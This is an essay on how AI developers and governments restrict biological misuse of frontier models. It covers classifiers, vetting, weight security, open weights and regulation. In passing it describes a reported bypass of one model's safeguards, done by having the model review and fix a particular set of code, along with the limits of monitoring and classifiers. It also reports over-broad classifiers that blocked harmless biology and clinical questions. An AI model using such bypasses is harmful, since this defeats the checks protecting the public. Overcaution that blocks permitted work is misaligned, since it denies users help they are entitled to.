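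Classifiers are separate from the main model. When one flags a request or an answer, the system can block it or pass the question to a weaker model. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a "constitution", a set of rules for which content to allow or block. The company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier within weeks, without changing the main model.

Account monitoring covers what a user does over time, since a series of requests can be worrying even when no single one is. To do this, the developer has to keep records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, and promised not to train new models on it. It made an exception after feedback from customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that eligible customers can use the model without having their traffic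 kept until the company finishes a new system, which will run the checks on records in the customer's own cloud storage. The exception still applied in November. Classifiers can still check each request from these customers, but Anthropic presumably cannot review a month of their requests together.

Vetting, the newest of these layers, restricts an ability to people or organisations the developer has checked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) listed identity checks on users as experimental, whereas every member company's framework already included refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. A year later, vetting had become the main way for scientists to use the biological abilities of the strongest models.

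The last layer protects the weights from theft, because a thief with a copy could run the model without going through the developer. Developers limit which staff can reach the weights, encrypt saved copies and restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If a model takes up two terabytes and data can leave at only two megabytes a second, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

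### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. Anyone could use the model from the first day. The main safeguard on use was a set of classifiers that screened for a narrow range of questions about weapons, and the security measures included a limit on outgoing data.

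Few biologists ask the questions that those classifiers blocked, so if Anthropic was wrong about the danger, it had spent some money and annoyed a small number of users. A company can reasonably act on weak evidence when the consequences of a mistake are so small. However, the classifiers' narrow scope also limited their protection. They were aimed at novices and known weapons, and their successors let through some of the expert work that Anthropic described in its five cases.

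### One model in two forms

By June 2026, Anthropic was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough". It was concerned that well-resourced people might seek help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

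Anthropic offered one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights but fewer safeguards, was available only to vetted users. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about biology or chemistry, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. At first, the classifiers diverted most questions on either subject. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

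Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no diversion. Programmers may find that figure reassuring, but biologists can learn very little from it about their own sessions. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the system diverted all of them, the other 98% could still run normally.

Even an accurate classifier will stop many harmless questions, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million biology questions come from people planning harm, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company could not reasonably ban all those users or investigate each of them. Answering their questions with a weaker model does much less harm to the innocent majority, so the company can use a broader classifier.

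This arrangement depends on the weaker model staying well behind. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to a newer model, Opus 5. It still did so in November, when it released Fable 5.2, although Opus 5.5 was already available. Scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* may help explain why. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could access, scored 79.1%. As its cheaper models improve, Anthropic will have to put stronger safeguards on them too, and people whose questions it diverts will fall further behind everyone else.

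### The August 2026 change

Fable 5's first biology classifier frustrated many users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that it stopped some sessions mid-task over harmless requests. One observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after Anthropic had loosened the safeguards.

In early August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, diverted about 85% fewer biology questions from Fable to Opus 5. Fable could now help more often with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and support doctors and nurses more with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

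The classifier is meant to block harmful requests, dual-use requests and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic made this margin very wide at launch and narrowed it in August. The company says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. Its announcement did not compare how many dangerous requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can see how users benefited but cannot tell whether the change weakened protection.

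In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related diversions, but in September it applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, Anthropic was later willing to let Fable answer more than four in five of the biology requests it diverted at launch. The overall reduction in diversions could be smaller if the September description is right. Professional researchers gained little in either case.

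Starting with a broad classifier and narrowing it was still sensible, because one that is too narrow could let somebody cause irreversible harm. A classifier that is too broad wastes people's time until the company fixes it. Anthropic says its alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months.

### Access for vetted scientists

Professional biologists have to apply for access to the full abilities of these models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks and to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants had enrolled by late August, about eleven weeks after Fable's launch. By then the company was working with the US government on what became the Life Sciences Verification Program.

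The plan had also become more cautious. In September, Anthropic said participants would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, rather than with no biology safeguards. Only US organisations had access to the model at the time. Researchers could apply by November. The equivalent programme for computer security was further ahead. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for different kinds of work.

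OpenAI offers vetted users a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also describes a route to less restricted versions of the company's ordinary services for "select institutions that have service agreements" with it. Before granting access, OpenAI considers evidence such as an institution's biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

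Scientists outside these programmes may be at a large disadvantage. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to them in laboratory tests, while 10–15% is typical in the field. At these rates, a scientist who needs five working proteins would have to make about 10 with Mythos 5.1, compared with the usual 33 to 50. Part of this advantage may be available elsewhere, since Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on a similar test, but the public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards. Anthropic also offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, though as of August biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models.

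Vetting favours large institutions. A university hospital has lawyers to sign a service agreement and a safety committee to fill in the forms, while a small laboratory in a poor country may have neither, even if its staff are honest. Vetting can also approve someone who intends harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and a person in that position would probably pass most companies' checks. Developers should therefore monitor vetted users as well, and give each of them access only to the capabilities their work requires.

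Faster checks would give researchers more use of a model without admitting anyone less trustworthy. Suppose 8,000 laboratories qualify for a model in its first year. If they wait three months on average, they get 6,000 laboratory-years of use that year. If they wait two weeks, they get about 7,700.

The case for restriction is strongest for the ability the red line covers. Very few scientists need a model to design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, so withholding that ability does little harm to medicine. The harm grows because classifiers cannot reliably distinguish such work from vaccine research or gene therapy, so developers block neighbouring subjects too. Blocking these subjects for the general public is reasonable while classifiers are this imprecise, if legitimate scientists can get access in days or weeks. If they have to wait most of a year, the harm from delayed treatments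 could easily outweigh the added safety.

### The pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The pause did not affect Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier. Because the pause applies only to general release, Anthropic can still give new models to vetted users.

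In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants governments to adopt, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Amodei may extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

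This is the closest Anthropic has come to withholding its strongest models from the public since it restricted Mythos Preview, but the effect depends on how long the pause lasts. Its three Fable models came out in June, September and November, ten to twelve weeks apart. If the next one would not have been ready before February, a pause ending in January would delay nothing. A pause lasting into the summer would be a much stronger sign that the company is willing to lose sales over concerns about misuse.

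### Astra as a precedent

No leading developer has said that a model has reached its top threshold in biology. The nearest precedent is in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any field. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have reached this level, and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting the main one on August 28 under stricter rules. It released the model broadly on September 3.

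Astra had stronger safeguards than its predecessor. In tests where people or programs tried to get forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. To protect the model inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies, tightened isolation and monitored everything the model did, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could wrongly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

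OpenAI itself decided that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". If it did the same in biology, it would pause some work, strengthen the safeguards, limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users and release everything else. This seems the most likely outcome, because the framework calls for a halt at Critical in both fields and OpenAI already has a trusted access programme for biologists. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, which could change that.

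Developers have good reason to treat biology more strictly than cybersecurity. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can often fix it within days, so giving defenders early access makes the later public release safer. Defenders against a new pathogen would need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, even if they had the model first. OpenAI could also test Astra directly on a real browser and operating system, whereas tests in biology have to rely on proxy tasks.

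A small failure rate also matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. If a model refused 91.5% of dangerous requests and a separate classifier independently caught 95% of the rest, about four in 1,000 would still get an answer. Four successful break-ins would be serious, but companies can restore their systems and learn from the attacks. A single pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had learned from it.

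The main counterargument is that biology has physical barriers that hacking does not. Someone who gets a working attack program from a model can use it the same evening, but a pathogen design still requires a laboratory, materials and skill, so each failure of the biology safeguards is much less likely to cause harm. This would justify similar treatment if the possible harms were similar in size. The argument is weaker for a model at the threshold for novel threats, because the people most likely to misuse such a model already have laboratories.

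Fable 5's launch is therefore a better template for biology than Astra's. A developer could sell the model for programming and office work, send almost all biology requests to a weaker model, and open up one subject at a time as it gained evidence that its safeguards worked. It should also withhold help with designing new pathogens from most vetted scientists, who don't need it for their work. Four weeks would be enough to set up these limits, because a broad block is much easier to build than a precise one, but probably not enough to protect the weights against a well-funded thief.

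### Public weights

All these arrangements depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run it on their own computers. The French company Mistral did this in October 2026 with Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Amazon did it on December 1 with Ergo. The best models with public weights are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones.

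| Layer | Where it works | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | In the model | It comes with every copy, but the developer cannot stop people changing the copy |
| Classifiers | On the developer's computers | They run only if the new operator chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring | In the developer's records | The developer has no accounts to monitor |
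| Vetting | At the point of access | Anyone can download the model |
| Protection of weights | In the data centre | Nothing, because everyone can have a copy |

A developer that has published a model's weights can still offer its own version with every safeguard switched on, but people who want to avoid the safeguards will use another copy.

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, a measure that remains effective after the model is published. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some of its members' frameworks include this, but cautions that the same knowledge is often useful for vaccine research and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless data. Filtering probably works better for specific facts about known agents than for the general skill at biological design that a novel threat would require.

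The important decision for an open model therefore comes before release, and it should be based on what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI took this approach with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It first trained a private version to be as capable in biology as it could, and released the weights after finding that even that version fell short of its High threshold. The test has to leave a large margin because methods for improving a model will advance after its release, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

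Public weights also make the safeguards on closed models less effective. The Forum warns that these safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them. If public models are eight months behind closed ones, restricting access delays the spread of an ability by about eight months. That is long enough for governments and suppliers to extend DNA order screening or improve outbreak detection, but only if they start before the public models catch up.

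## Who besides the developer can stop a release

Outsiders can inform a company's decision about a release by testing the model or checking the evidence, and they can embarrass the company by publishing what they find, but only a body with legal power can forbid the release. Testing and publicity are a substantial safeguard for most products, because a company that ignores a warning can still recall the product. Recalling a model achieves much less after somebody has used it to help design a pathogen.

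### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to fix the model's refusals before release. But OpenAI chose to invite SecureBio and could have ignored its findings. Outside experts can also review a company's risk reports, but Anthropic writes its reports between releases, so a model may already have been released when the review appears.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

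Embedded evaluators could learn of a biological danger much earlier than the public. They might see test results during training, or hear that staff disagree about whether a model has reached CB-2, while the company can still change its plans. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank supervisor reports to a regulator that can give the bank orders, and an evaluator at Anthropic has no such regulator to report to.

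Evaluators are also limited to checking promises a company has made. Anthropic has made no firm promise to withhold a model that reaches CB-2. If it released such a model with the protections it plans for that level, an evaluator could truthfully report that Anthropic had kept all its commitments.

### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's AI Act make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how they can meet them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

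| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | General models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Biological weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing one, where an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Making it much easier to develop or use one, or greatly increasing the harm one could do |
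| Before release | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the model's risk assessments, including any role for outside evaluators | Assess the risk, judge it acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Power over release | None in the statute | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
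| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes, and enough to cover a fine of 3% of its turnover in about 11 days.

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI found that a model was Critical in biology and released it without the safeguards its framework requires, the Attorney General could sue. But a developer can withdraw a commitment by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that makes firm promises faces more legal risk than one that says it "may" act.

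The law sets a stricter baseline. It does not count information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. But a company could not excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing to a rival's model.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so officials might hear about a dangerous model from employees of the company that built it. But President Trump has tried to limit such state laws, including through a December 2025 executive order on overriding them, described by the law firm Lathrop GPM. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

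The European rules go further. Under the Code, a company should proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company writes its own criteria, as it does its thresholds, but the Commission can disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act calls this last step a request, but a company that refuses can face the full fine.

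The Commission would usually act late. A company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, but can submit the full safety report as late as the day of release. After release, the Commission depends partly on incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the Act's definition of an incident suits finished AI systems better than the models inside them, and that a literal reading could defeat the purpose of reporting.

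### Early access for the US government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, reports that the administration had planned a 90-day review but cut it after companies argued that it would slow them down relative to China.

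The order focuses on hacking. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must devise classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and use them to decide which models the arrangement covers. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, lists the officials the director must consult, who cover cybersecurity, infrastructure security, and science and technology, with nobody from health or biosecurity.

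That wording would not cover a model that crossed a biological threshold but was mediocre at hacking. Today's leading general models are strong at both, so the government would probably see them anyway and could test their biological capabilities too. The Commerce Department also has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Thirty days is longer than SecureBio had with Astra, but about half as long as the Active Site trial spent in the laboratory.

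The order gives the government no power to refuse a release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The think tank adds that the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know whether the final version covers biology.

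### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to take two models off the market. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or gave any foreign national access, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

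The letter did not explain the specific security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It disagreed that a narrow bypass of this kind justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

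There is no public evidence that biology played any part. Mayer Brown cites reports that another US company had alerted officials to a bypass that exposed the model's hacking abilities. When Commerce relaxed the order on June 26, it let selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. It lifted the rest of the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. However, Fortune (2026) notes that Fable's restrictions covered biology as well as cybersecurity, and that officials kept the model off the market despite them. This suggests that officials were unwilling to rely on a developer's safeguards alone, which would matter just as much in a biological case.

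To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

#### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this basis "novel and uncertain". Fable users send questions and get answers, but never receive the model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model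 on its answers. But the article notes that the same rules exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Commerce might have a firmer legal basis in a biological case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used this power to restrict sales of chips to China. The power is a better fit for a model that could design a pathogen than a rule about military intelligence is for a model that finds software flaws. But its earlier letters to companies named particular customers who might be involved in weapons work, while a public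 release has millions of customers who are not under suspicion.

Another limit of export controls is that they restrict foreigners, while a person planning an attack could be American. The June order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that verified nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling the model to US citizens.

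Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that the episode exposed an enormous government power with no coherent rules for its use, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Officials seem able to use this power just by asking. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic and concludes that the voluntary system is really a form of licensing. If so, officials worried about a model's biological capabilities could probably delay its release with a phone call. They could also do this for bad reasons, and the public might never learn why a release was delayed.

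### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

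The Accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

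The deadlines let the companies hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor could still make useful checks for biology, for example that a classifier runs on every request or that a company acted on a worrying test result. But the auditor cannot stop a release, and the published deadlines do not mention biological weapons. The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

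### Amodei's proposal for a law

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government openly use the power that Commerce exercised by letter. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

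In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside each company.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without human control.
5. Companies must pace the frontier, so that safety work keeps up with new abilities.

The proposal would let the government block training as well as releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This is important for a pathogen-capable model because thieves could steal it even if its release were blocked. A ban on training could keep the company from creating the model until it had secured its computers.

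A regulator would have difficulty knowing when to block training, because nobody can test a model before it is trained and developers cannot yet predict exactly when a biological ability will appear. The regulator would probably have to require tests at intervals during training and stop the run if the results came close to a threshold. It could also refuse permission to train a much larger model until the company had strong enough security, a condition that would not depend on predicting biological abilities.

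The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That would give evaluators more time with the model but would not by itself prevent the company from selling it.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough. For example, if a pandemic killed 100,000 people, the harm would come to $1 trillion at $10 million per death, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. Liability for that amount would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion, so the company would have no further financial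 reason to prevent the next million deaths.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In September, he had said that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

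Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both object to companies controlling the rules, which is an argument for letting the government block releases, provided the companies don't decide how that power works.

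The charge of regulatory capture is most plausible for rules that cost every company about the same. An audit that costs $20 million is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. But a rule that applied only to models above a biological threshold would apply first to the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei's support for state laws and liability also counts against the charge, since a company seeking protection would prefer a single weak federal law. Capture could still happen through the tests if officials adopted a company's definition of a dangerous model. They don't have to do that in biology, because the government has its own weapons experts and secret information that the companies lack.

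#### Antitrust

Companies that try to coordinate on holding back releases face another legal problem. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

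This should not deter a company from acting on its own to withhold a dangerous model, because the subscribers' claim depends on an agreement between companies. Even a joint promise never to help design pathogens would probably be easy to defend, since it would restrict a service with almost no legitimate customers. An agreement to delay whole models would be riskier, because customers would also lose the programming and office work those models do. A law requiring every company to delay would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with their rivals.

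### Which body could stop a release today

Suppose a US company finds that its new model can replace a world-leading specialist in pathogen design, and plans to release it next week with weak safeguards. California could fine the company if the release violated the company's own framework, but SB 53 would not let the state block the release. The National Security Agency could only advise. An auditor or embedded evaluator could object, and could publish the objection if its contract allowed.

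The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a release, because legislators wrote that power for this kind of model. But it covers only the EU market, and the Commission would probably need more than a week to gather evidence and hear the company's reply. China requires chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public, but the leading US models are not on sale there.

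In the United States, no body has clear authority to forbid the release because of what the model can do in biology. The Commerce Department is the most likely to stop it in time. It could send a letter the same day, and the company would probably comply first and argue about the law later, as Anthropic did.

The Commerce Department would have a stronger legal position if the company planned to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them receives the technology itself. But the department would have to act before publication, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.
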